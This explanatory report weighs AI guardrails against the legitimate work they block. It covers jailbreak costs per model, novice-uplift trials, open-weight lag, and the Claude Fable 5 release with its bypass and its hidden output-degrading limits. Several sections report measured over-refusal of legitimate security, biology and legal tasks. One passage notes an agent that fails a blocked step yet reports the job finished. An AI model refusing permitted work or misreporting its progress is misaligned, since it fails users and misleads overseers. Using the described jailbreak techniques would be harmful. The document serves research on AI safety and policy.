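Biological misuse is one of the best-defended areas. AISI found jailbreaks much more easily for other kinds of request, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. Guardrails also don't improve automatically as models do. In data from a public attack competition, a model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well it resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences. More broadly, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time, given ten attempts.

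*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the nonprofit research group FAR.AI, measures the effort needed to jailbreak a model by estimating how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area, such as chemical weapons or hacking. It built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models.

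| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all areas tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably over $14,000 |

These are costs for someone who runs the toolkit without much skill. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The costs also cover only getting an answer, and AISI notes about its own tests that a model may be willing to answer but give an answer that is wrong or that a novice couldn't use.

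FAR.AI concludes that everyone's safety depends on the model with the weakest safeguards, because an attacker refused by one model will try the next. If all four models were equally capable, anyone could get the help from Grok for $58, and the other three companies' safeguards would prevent almost nothing. Those safeguards matter more when the models they guard can do much that Grok cannot. The chikungunya platform tried another model after being refused, as FAR.AI predicts, while the bird flu researcher ended up with less capable help.

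### Trials with novices

Bypassing a guardrail helps an attacker only if the model's output is useful. Researchers have measured that usefulness by comparing people who had a model with people who had only the internet. These trials help set an upper limit on the harm guardrails can prevent, though they do not test the guardrails themselves.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only instruction was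 safety training and, before the random assignment, a lesson in using language models. The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers cannot explain the trial's result.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them runs from about 0.25 to 2.6.

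There were signs of a smaller benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis devised after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated an improvement of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

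One explanation for the weak result is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing the work. If that is the main barrier, better models may not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for another explanation in the participants' chats and notebooks. They focused on a task that required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, and 12 of them completed the task. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, which makes the success rate 41% (12 of 29).

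So bad advice was probably part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes. They expect future trials to find more benefit. But the 29 people who chose correctly may have been more able than the rest, in which case better advice would not raise everyone else to a 41% success rate.

Models already help novices substantially with biology work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outperformed experts with only the internet on three of the four task sets that experts attempted. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. AISI reports that non-experts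 who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure for recovering a virus.

Anthropic's own trials show the same pattern. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and experts graded the plans. Participants with a version of Claude 4 with its safeguards removed scored much higher than those with only the internet, and made fewer errors that would have ruined the plan. An earlier laboratory pilot found no benefit from Claude, but it had only eight participants and used simple tasks at which everyone did well.

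The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. It suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues did not find that earlier experience changed the effect, but few of their participants had much experience.

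Classifiers on the models of mid-2025 probably averted little harm from complete novices working alone on viruses. Even that is uncertain, since the trial's results are compatible with a 2.6-fold effect, and a small rise in the chance of a pandemic would add a lot of expected harm. No comparable public trial exists for the much stronger models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, and developers had replaced the models by then. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends that a new trial be run every six months and that companies build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Building early seems right if a safeguard takes longer to build than a new model takes to arrive, but it means putting guardrails on some models that would have helped nobody do harm.

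### Distressed users and minors

Guardrails are also meant to protect users, but there is less evidence on how well they do. AISI surveyed 2,028 people in the UK and found that 33% had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, while 8% of all respondents did so weekly and 4% daily. The survey indicates how many people might need protection, but AISI did not test whether any guardrail protects them.

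AISI also looked at an online forum for users of the companion app CharacterAI. When the service went down, posts per hour rose, in one case to more than 30 times the average, and many people described anxiety or trouble sleeping. People who post during an outage are not typical users, but their reaction suggests that a guardrail which abruptly ends a conversation could hurt some of the people it is meant to protect.

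OpenAI's protections for teenagers include stricter defaults on sensitive subjects, quiet hours and reminders to take a break. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, announced OpenAI's support for SB 1119, a California bill that would require age checks, parental controls and independent audits for companion chatbots that minors use. Lehane gives no figures on whether such measures reduce harm.

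The measures that work for weapons-related guardrails work poorly for those meant to protect users in distress. A teenager in distress is usually not trying to defeat the guardrail, so the number of hours an expert needs to break it is mostly irrelevant. Counting blocked messages is no better, because a refusal may drive away someone who would have accepted a helpline number. A developer could introduce a new protection to some users before others and compare how the two groups fare, but the worst outcomes are rare and usually happen where the developer cannot see them.

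### Capability gain and the severity of a jailbreak

All the trials measure capability gain, which depends on what the model is compared with. Most compared it with the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compared the company's new model, Beam, with a rival model, Kimi K3, by asking novices to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. If a dangerous model adds a lot to what people find on the internet but nothing to what they get from Kimi K3, releasing it would add little danger. Reflection's trial was small, its results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

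In 2026, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity that includes this kind of comparison. The scale scores each jailbreak on capability gain and three other factors.

| Axis | What it measures | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Output as good as an expert's, or a large speed-up for experts |
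| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | One technique that works for many tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | The effort and skill needed to turn it into a working attack | A model that does most of the work itself |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | A technique that is already public |

The sum of the four scores gives one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the level, for instance if the weakness will take a long time to fix, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

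Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of systems, and the jailbreak would rate as severe. If a jailbroken model produced the same output today, the rating would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

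A guardrail prevents less harm as other tools catch up, even if it works as well as ever. Anthropic accounts for this with Fable 5 by aiming to block the model from finding security holes that other widely available models cannot find. It is less concerned about holes those models can find, though its safety margin still catches many requests to look for them. A developer who follows this policy has to keep checking what other models can do and loosen the guardrail when they catch up.

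### Open-weight models and the current lag

The strongest reason to doubt that guardrails prevent much harm is that open-weight models catch up quickly and anyone can remove their guardrails. AISI reports that doing so is quick and cheap, and that the developer cannot fix weaknesses in copies that other people hold. Leicht points out in *Locked Down* that the US government accepted the release of Fable 5 because of classifiers, and that classifiers will never work as a safeguard on an open model.

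The *Frontier AI Trends Report* put open models four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability, depending on the test. The most recent figure for cybersecurity comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in which the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

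If open models continue to lag closed ones by about half a year, a guardrail on a closed model can keep a given ability from attackers for about that long. After that, a determined attacker can use an open model instead. Despite this serious limit, guardrails still have some use, because each new closed model brings new abilities, and each of those gets its own delay. Whether the delay averts harm or only postpones it depends on what people do in the meantime.

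### The defender's window

Restricted release can give defenders a head start. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that the company had begun releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, so that they could find and fix security holes before attackers had similarly strong models. He wrote this after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, which convinced him that OpenAI had underestimated the agents. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* defines the window as the defenders' head start over attackers who use open-weight models. AISI had earlier called much the same idea an "adaptation buffer".

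How much the window helps depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose defenders with a new model need a month to find 1,000 security holes in their systems and can then fix 150 a month. Suppose also that attackers can exploit every open hole as soon as they have an equally good model. A hole that attackers can exploit for one month counts as one "hole-month" of exposure.

| When attackers get an equal model | Holes still open at that point | Total exposure in hole-months |
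|---|---|---|
| At the same time as defenders | 1,000 | 4,333 |
| 4 months later | 550 | 1,008 |
| 7 months later | 100 | 33 |

With a four-month lag, defenders have fixed fewer than half the holes by the time attackers catch up, but total exposure is still 77% lower than with simultaneous release. A seven-month lag lowers it by 99%. But if defenders can fix only 50 holes a month, a four-month lag lowers exposure by 34%, so faster repairs can matter as much as a longer lag.

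Repairs do seem to be the bottleneck. In Patch the Planet, a project in which AI and human experts look for flaws in open-source software, OpenAI reported 1,885 issues and 661 patches across 65 software projects. Some of the issues may be harmless, and the figures do not include how long the patches took. Many of these projects have small teams with little time or money. Even after a team writes a patch, every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Attackers can study a published patch to learn what it fixes, then attack those who have not installed it.

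The example also assumes that attackers wait for an open model. An expert who can jailbreak a closed model in seven hours does not have to wait seven months for an open one. Others may steal a customer's access, as one ShinyHunters affiliate did for about three weeks, or use a closed model with weaker safeguards. Guardrails on closed models have to hold throughout the window, and they may not hold against a well-funded state. They are more likely to hold against the far more numerous criminals with less skill and patience.

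OpenAI has a commercial interest because it sells the kind of security tools that Brockman urges companies to adopt. But his argument does not depend on whose tools they use, and it holds in cybersecurity if organisations patch quickly, since the lag that AISI measured gives them enough time. The argument is much weaker in biology, where the equivalents of a patch are vaccines, treatments and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these take years to develop or put in place, so a six-month delay may prevent little harm unless that work is already under way.

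### The case for wide availability

A staged release gives a capable model to trusted defenders first, then to a wider group, and finally to everyone. Supporters of open models can accept this head start, the defender's window, and still want it to be short. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software may never get onto a developer's list of trusted defenders, and would have to wait for the last stage. If attackers will have a similar open model within months anyway, a longer wait leaves these defenders worse off.

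Anthropic makes a related point about security holes, despite its own restrictions. It argues that when many available models can find a hole, Fable should be free to find and fix it too, because defenders gain more than attackers from knowing about it. Lehane writes that open models can help with cybersecurity and suit organisations that need to keep their data on their own computers. AISI, which has documented how easily people remove open models' safeguards, also lists benefits of openness, including more competition and more outside scrutiny.

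Leicht worries more about power. If governments and a few companies decide who may use the best models, he expects restrictions to accumulate and outsiders to lose their ability to challenge them. He would accept much more misuse in exchange for wider access. Someone who gives more weight to a possible pandemic would not, and measuring the lag will not settle that disagreement.

The two sides could disagree less if developers found a way to keep dangerous abilities out of an open model permanently. Leicht urges supporters of open models to fund research on this. AISI reported in October 2026 that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked well and left other abilities mostly intact, but that further training might bring the dangerous abilities back.

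## Legitimate work that guardrails block

A developer has to weigh the harm that guardrails prevent against the legitimate work they block. Guardrails affect some users more than others. Even when the refusal rate across all traffic is low, such as the 0.05% for Anthropic's newer classifiers, it can be much higher for people whose daily work involves viruses or computer break-ins. Some models are also more likely to refuse a harmless prompt if it names a particular ethnic or religious group.

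### A student cyber-defence competition

In the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students protect live computer systems while professional hackers attack them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests from the competition and found that language models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

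Refusal rates differed more between tasks. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing weak points before an attacker finds them), 34.3% of those about malware analysis, 22.7% of those about vulnerability assessment and 18.9% of those about incident response. They refused no requests about log analysis, which needs little of an attacker's vocabulary.

The models refused 30.5% of requests containing any of 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", compared with 11.2% of the rest. But a statistical model that used only these words and any mention of authorisation predicted refusals little better than chance (AUC 0.572, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). One that used a numerical representation of the whole request did much better (0.827). Campbell and colleagues conclude that models refuse requests whose overall meaning resembles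 harmful material. Defenders' requests often resemble it because stopping an attack requires knowing how it works.

The models refused students' requests more often when the requests mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that the user was on the "blue team" (the defending side). They refused 21.8% of these requests and 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues offer two explanations. A justification may make the model more cautious by marking the request as sensitive, or training may have taught models to distrust claims of permission because people attempting jailbreaks often invent them. Nobody has tested one explanation against the other.

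Students may also have mentioned their permission mainly when asking for something that sounded dangerous. To check this, Campbell and colleagues removed mentions of authorisation from refused requests and kept the technical content. The refusal rate for that set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests the effect is real, but some of the original requests might have succeeded on a second try without any changes, and the paper doesn't report rerunning them. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50% for requests with both attack words and authorisation, is weaker evidence because the published percentages imply that only about ten requests contained both.

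All three models date from 2024. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching the answers for set phrases, and they counted vague, generic advice as a refusal. The phrases included warnings such as "potentially malicious", so a helpful analysis of a suspicious file could count as a refusal, and the rate for malware analysis may be too high. Three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and found refusals in 35%, while the phrase search flagged 50%. The researchers treat their rates as upper bounds.

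### Newer models and security work

Newer models answer ordinary security questions well. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions from a public security forum to eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6. On a subset of 25 plainly benign questions, the models gave complete answers 199 times out of 200. When a question was ambiguous, for example about whether the user had permission, they did so 75.3% of the time.

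Guardrails still often block longer jobs in which a model works through a program's code with tools. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 430 vulnerable programs and asked separately for an analysis of each program's flaw, a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real) and a working exploit. Security experts rated how much each proof of concept would help an attacker. The researchers classed all 430 analyses and the 157 least dangerous proofs of concept as safe.

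Five of the seven closed models refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, and also refused 28% to 62% of the safe requests. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate and refused five of the 430 analyses. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest and refused nearly half of the analyses. These figures count a switch to a fallback model as a refusal, so some users would still have got an answer.

The companies' filters and fallbacks accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, whereas Campbell and colleagues had counted refusals in the models' own text. A filter may act late in a task, so a user may pay for a lot of work and get little from it. Claude Opus 4.8 processed about 247,000 tokens (pieces of text) on average before a refusal.

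Stating a purpose has no consistent effect on newer models. Saebo and colleagues added a line of context to 50 of the tasks, saying, for instance, that the user was on a security team or testing a client's system. Three of the five models given this context hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 53.4% of safe requests without the context and between 37.0% and 50.7% with it, so here too an explanation made the model accept fewer safe requests. GPT-5.6 Terra became more permissive and refused fewer of the risky requests.

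Results from *SudoBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, are more encouraging. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was told what it was authorised to do, it completed 60.0% of authorised requests, up from 31.9%. This may be because a list of permissions from the system an agent runs in is more specific than a claim that any user can type. Even with this information, models sometimes refused simply because a file contained sensitive material, such as personnel data.

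### Medicine, biology, law and education

Most models rarely refuse medical questions outright. *HealMed* (2026) asked four models 400 open-ended medical questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. GPT-4o's refusals were mostly in Swahili, where it refused 1.5% of questions, and Zulu, where it refused 2.0%. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) tested models with false medical evidence, and a check of 1,600 answers found no refusals, even of potentially hazardous questions.

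Professionals may still get some refusals. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of 610 mental-health conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric drugs or requests from users writing as clinicians. Of the 20 models tested, 18 refused none. The main exception to these low refusal rates in medicine is Fable 5, which refused between 8.0% and 99.4% of the questions on five of the eight tests in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026).

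Research biologists get many more false alarms. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI agents, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it, on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. One task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when developing antivenoms. The agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks. They refused 1% to 62% of another 46 tasks that concealed a danger, such as a request to produce an unnamed protein that turns out to be a toxin. Nearly all the agents refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the dangerous ones.

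Most of the refusals came from the companies' filters. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model itself declined only 4%. The filters seem to have reacted to words in the request and missed dangers in the attached data. However, Wintermute and colleagues deliberately kept suspicious words out of the dangerous tasks, and the routine tasks were full of them, so the test was a worst case for the filters.

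Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, controlled for this by writing 47 protein-design tasks in three versions that differed only in the protein. They gave each version to 19 models five times. These are the shares that seven of the models refused.

| Model | Ordinary human protein | Protein from a dangerous pathogen | Toxin, or protein from a tightly controlled pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
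| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused work on ordinary human proteins more than twice as often as Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 already refused every task involving toxins and tightly controlled pathogens, as well as 15 separate requests with clearly harmful aims, so in this test the newer model's extra strictness mostly added false alarms. Grok 4.20 distinguished best between ordinary proteins and the most dangerous ones. But even the tasks about toxins had a legitimate research purpose, so refusing all of them is not necessarily right. Both biology studies come largely from people at companies that would probably benefit if models refused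 less biology.

Lawyers who must keep case files confidential often use small models on their own computers. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) gave four such models 1,000 harmless prompts on subjects like violence and crime. Three refused much more often when the user first claimed to be a defence lawyer or a supreme court's legal counsel, and the researchers put the overall increase at 2 to 20 times. The fourth model, Qwen 3, almost never refused.

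They then asked the models to extract the key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. In English, Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% of the paragraphs when the user gave no role and 69.0% when the user claimed to work for a supreme court. Gemma 4 refused almost none either way. Kucherenko and colleagues tested only models with up to about eight billion parameters, not the much larger ones that companies offer online.

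Nobody appears to have measured how often guardrails block legitimate work in education, though they could plausibly block a chemistry teacher planning a demonstration or a history teacher collecting wartime propaganda. *EduGuardBench* (2025) tests models in the role of a teacher, but it grades how well they refuse harmful requests, and it gives the highest grade to refusals that explain why the act would be wrong.

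### Why rewording can reverse a refusal

Suppose a classifier blocks questions that score above 0.50. If one phrasing of a harmless question scores 0.48 and another scores 0.52, the user gets an answer to the first and a refusal to the second. Refusal training sets no explicit threshold, but a model learns a similar boundary from its training examples and must extend it to new phrasings. Much professional work in security and biology lies near this boundary, where small changes of wording matter most.

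Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, tested how consistently models refuse similar prompts, using about 10,000 prompts reworded from 2,000 originals. For each prompt a model refused, they found the most similar prompts it had answered and scored how strongly the refusal conflicted with those answers. About half of Llama 2's refusals conflicted badly, but almost none of Qwen 3's did. Qwen 3 refused more often than its predecessor but more consistently, so a strict model can still be predictable.

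Most of these models are old. Anonto and colleagues also selected prompts that seemed moderately risky, where reversals are most likely. They accepted fairly loose rewordings, so some of the conflicts may reflect a real change in meaning.

Earlier parts of a conversation can also affect whether a model answers. In Yang and colleagues' test, the share of ambiguous security questions that got a full answer fell from 75.3% to 57.8% when the conversation already contained a refusal. One mistaken refusal may therefore lead to others until the user starts a new conversation.

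A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, but an agent working unattended may not. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent responding to a break-in could fail at the blocked step and still report that it had finished the job.

### How users react to a refusal

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises two user studies which found that people prefer partial help to a bare refusal. Wester and colleagues (2024) found that users rated brief denials as more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than answers that gave some information or suggested something else. Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that users viewed an unexplained refusal more negatively than an answer that gave safe general information but left out the dangerous details.

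This supports training methods that reward safe partial answers, but a better rating does not mean the user could finish the job. A student trying to secure a server during an attack may prefer general advice to a refusal but find it no more useful. Campbell and colleagues counted such advice as a refusal, which is fair only if the advice did not help.

Li and colleagues also studied how 16 models respond to 200 harmful prompts. When the models refused, they gave an ethical reason 70% of the time and offered a safe alternative 39% of the time. The share of refusals that included an apology fell from over 90% in early 2024 to between 0% and 4% by early 2026 for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. About 40% of refusals expressed disapproval of the request, even when the subject was suicide or self-harm. Li and colleagues did not test how users react to this style. If models also refuse harmless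 requests this way, a nurse asking about overdoses might get a moral lecture instead of an answer.

### Defenders, attackers and other tools

Campbell and colleagues argue that guardrails that mistakenly block cybersecurity work put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can use models without guardrails while defenders rely on models with them. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products, adds in *The safety penalty* that guardrails become more restrictive as models get better at hacking, and advises organisations to monitor how often models refuse their requests.

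Saebo and colleagues recount that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, leading models refused to help with critical parts of the defence. Hugging Face switched to open-weight models that it ran itself. Attackers can do the same. The three open-weight models in *CyberDualEval* refused almost nothing and succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results Saebo and colleagues could check. When GPT-6 Astra refused to provide an exploit, the user could often have got one from these models.

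But Hugging Face could switch models too, so the defender's disadvantage is mainly in time and preparation. An attacker can choose tools before starting, while a defender may have to set up a new model during an attack, which an employer's rules may forbid. Attackers also do not always switch, as Anthropic's reports of criminals using Claude show.

Blocking the most capable model can still matter if it can do things that no other tool can. *CyberDualEval* is a poor test of this because its tasks use known flaws, and the strongest models may be further ahead at finding new ones. Its success rates for Claude Opus 5.5 and the open-weight models are also not comparable. Opus 5.5 succeeded at 78.1% of the safe requests it accepted, all of which were for analysis, while the open-weight models succeeded at 62% to 68% of all safe requests. The lag that AISI measured for open-weight models is better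 evidence that a block denies attackers some capability, at least for a while.

Until an open-weight model can do the same security work, blocking that work on a closed model hinders attackers but also keeps defenders from using the strongest model to find and fix security holes, unless some of them can get access, for example by proving who they are. After an open-weight model catches up, the block mostly delays defenders.

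## The release of Claude Fable 5 behind strict guardrails

Claude Fable 5 is a good test of the trade-off because Anthropic offered one model in two forms and changed the guardrails on the public form several times in five months. Comparing the public form with Mythos 5, which has fewer guardrails, gives an idea of what the public lost. Anthropic produced most of the figures, but independent testers, security researchers and the US government also examined the model.

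### A wide safety margin at launch

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a larger safety margin than it had given any earlier model, knowing that false alarms would frustrate users. In the month before, it had doubled the number of people working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

A wide margin also protects against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, dangerous requests score at least 0.6, and a jailbreak can lower a request's score by 0.15. If the developer blocks everything above 0.5, the jailbreak gets some dangerous requests through, because it can lower a score of 0.6 to 0.45. If the developer blocks everything above 0.2, the jailbreak gets through only requests that originally scored 0.35 or less, which are harmless. However, the lower threshold also blocks every ordinary request scoring between 0.2 and 0.5.

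The launch test results were mostly good. According to Anthropic figures reported by SC Media, an automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of attempts on Fable 5 and 56.6% on Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker could rewind the conversation after being blocked, and its tasks were mostly simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server. Participants in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic disclosed that AISI had made progress towards one during brief testing.

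The block covered almost all of biology and chemistry. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had stopped only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company said it went further because it worried that well-funded groups would seek help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. A classifier that could separate dangerous research from ordinary biology would have taken longer to build, so Anthropic blocked most of both and promised to narrow the block later. It also used classifiers to detect distillation, the copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

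Anthropic reported that under 5% of sessions fell back to Opus 4.8. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, this figure includes fallbacks that stopped real misuse, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm. Real misuse is probably rare, however, so the true share may be close to that limit.

Security researchers complained within days. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force team said that Fable rejected anything indirectly related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a veteran of the field, said that asking for secure code was enough to be switched to the weaker model. Сизов (2026) relayed both comments in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable had rerouted his routine work on incident response and forensics.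 These are anecdotes, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, supports them by reporting that Fable 5 blocked significantly more purely defensive coding than its successor.

### What the averages hid

The overall fallback rate can be under 5% even if almost every session on one subject has a fallback. Suppose 3% of sessions are about biology or chemistry, and 98% of those have a fallback, compared with 2% of all other sessions. The overall rate is then 4.9%. The rate also falls when biologists give up on the model, because their sessions are no longer counted, even though the classifier is as strict as before.

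Independent tests showed this pattern. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collects the results. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, first with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable refused, then with every refusal counted as a failure.

| Test | With Opus 4.8's answers | With refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (economically useful tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
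| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The choice of scoring method hardly affected Fable 5's score on the Vals Index, but it moved the model from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond. The two scores can differ only on questions that Fable refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so Fable must have refused at least 37.6% of the GPQA questions. Vals AI also reported that Fable refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

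Opus 4.8 could answer most of the blocked GPQA questions, so users with the fallback lost little. Anthropic's apps switched models automatically, but API customers got only a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on. Exam questions may also understate the gap between the two models, since Anthropic says Fable's lead grows with the length and complexity of the task.

Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, most of them science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, the evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable handled alone and 17.6% on tasks where the guardrails brought in Opus 4.8. The combined rate was 22.0%, below GPT-5.5's 24.0%. These rates fit a fallback share of about 15% better than 35%, so the evaluators may have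 counted refusals and results on different sets of tasks.

Testers could also mistake one model for the other, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch in a separate log event and not in the answer. The evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. All the results apply to the guardrails as they were in June, and Anthropic can change a classifier at any time without changing the model's name.

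### Hidden limits on AI development

The system card for Fable 5 described another guardrail, which users would not have been able to see. It applied to requests about developing leading language models, such as work on pre-training, systems that spread training over many computers, or AI chip design. Anthropic would make Claude less effective at these tasks, for example by altering the request or steering the model (adjusting its internal activations as it produces an answer).

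Anthropic's reason for the limit was that recent models can speed up AI development, including work on their own successors. It worried about the overall pace, though it was uncertain how severe the risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would avoid helping the developers most willing to break that rule. The limit also hindered Anthropic's competitors, which gave the company a commercial reason for it.

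Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, called the passage one of the more "eyebrow-raising" details of a 319-page document. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted the biology and cybersecurity filters, which notify users when triggered, as frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's views. It described the hidden limits as the damaging part.

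Even someone who shares Anthropic's worry about the pace of AI has strong reason to object to secrecy. A user who sees a block can rephrase the request or switch to another model. If answers quietly get worse instead, a user may spend days looking for a mistake in their own code, and a safety researcher may publish a wrong estimate of what the model can do. Secrecy does have one advantage for the developer, because someone trying to evade the guardrails can learn from a visible block that the last attempt failed. The automated attacker in Anthropic's tests used that kind of feedback.

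After a strong negative reaction, Anthropic kept the limits but made them visible within two days. Flagged requests about AI development now go openly to a fallback model, and Anthropic amended the system card to say that these safeguards no longer differ in nature from the others.

### Nineteen days off the market

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) attributes the controls to the Commerce Department.

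The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a prompting technique that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several security holes and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same holes, and every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave attackers no added capability, and classed the bypass as a minor jailbreak that reached only into the safety margin.

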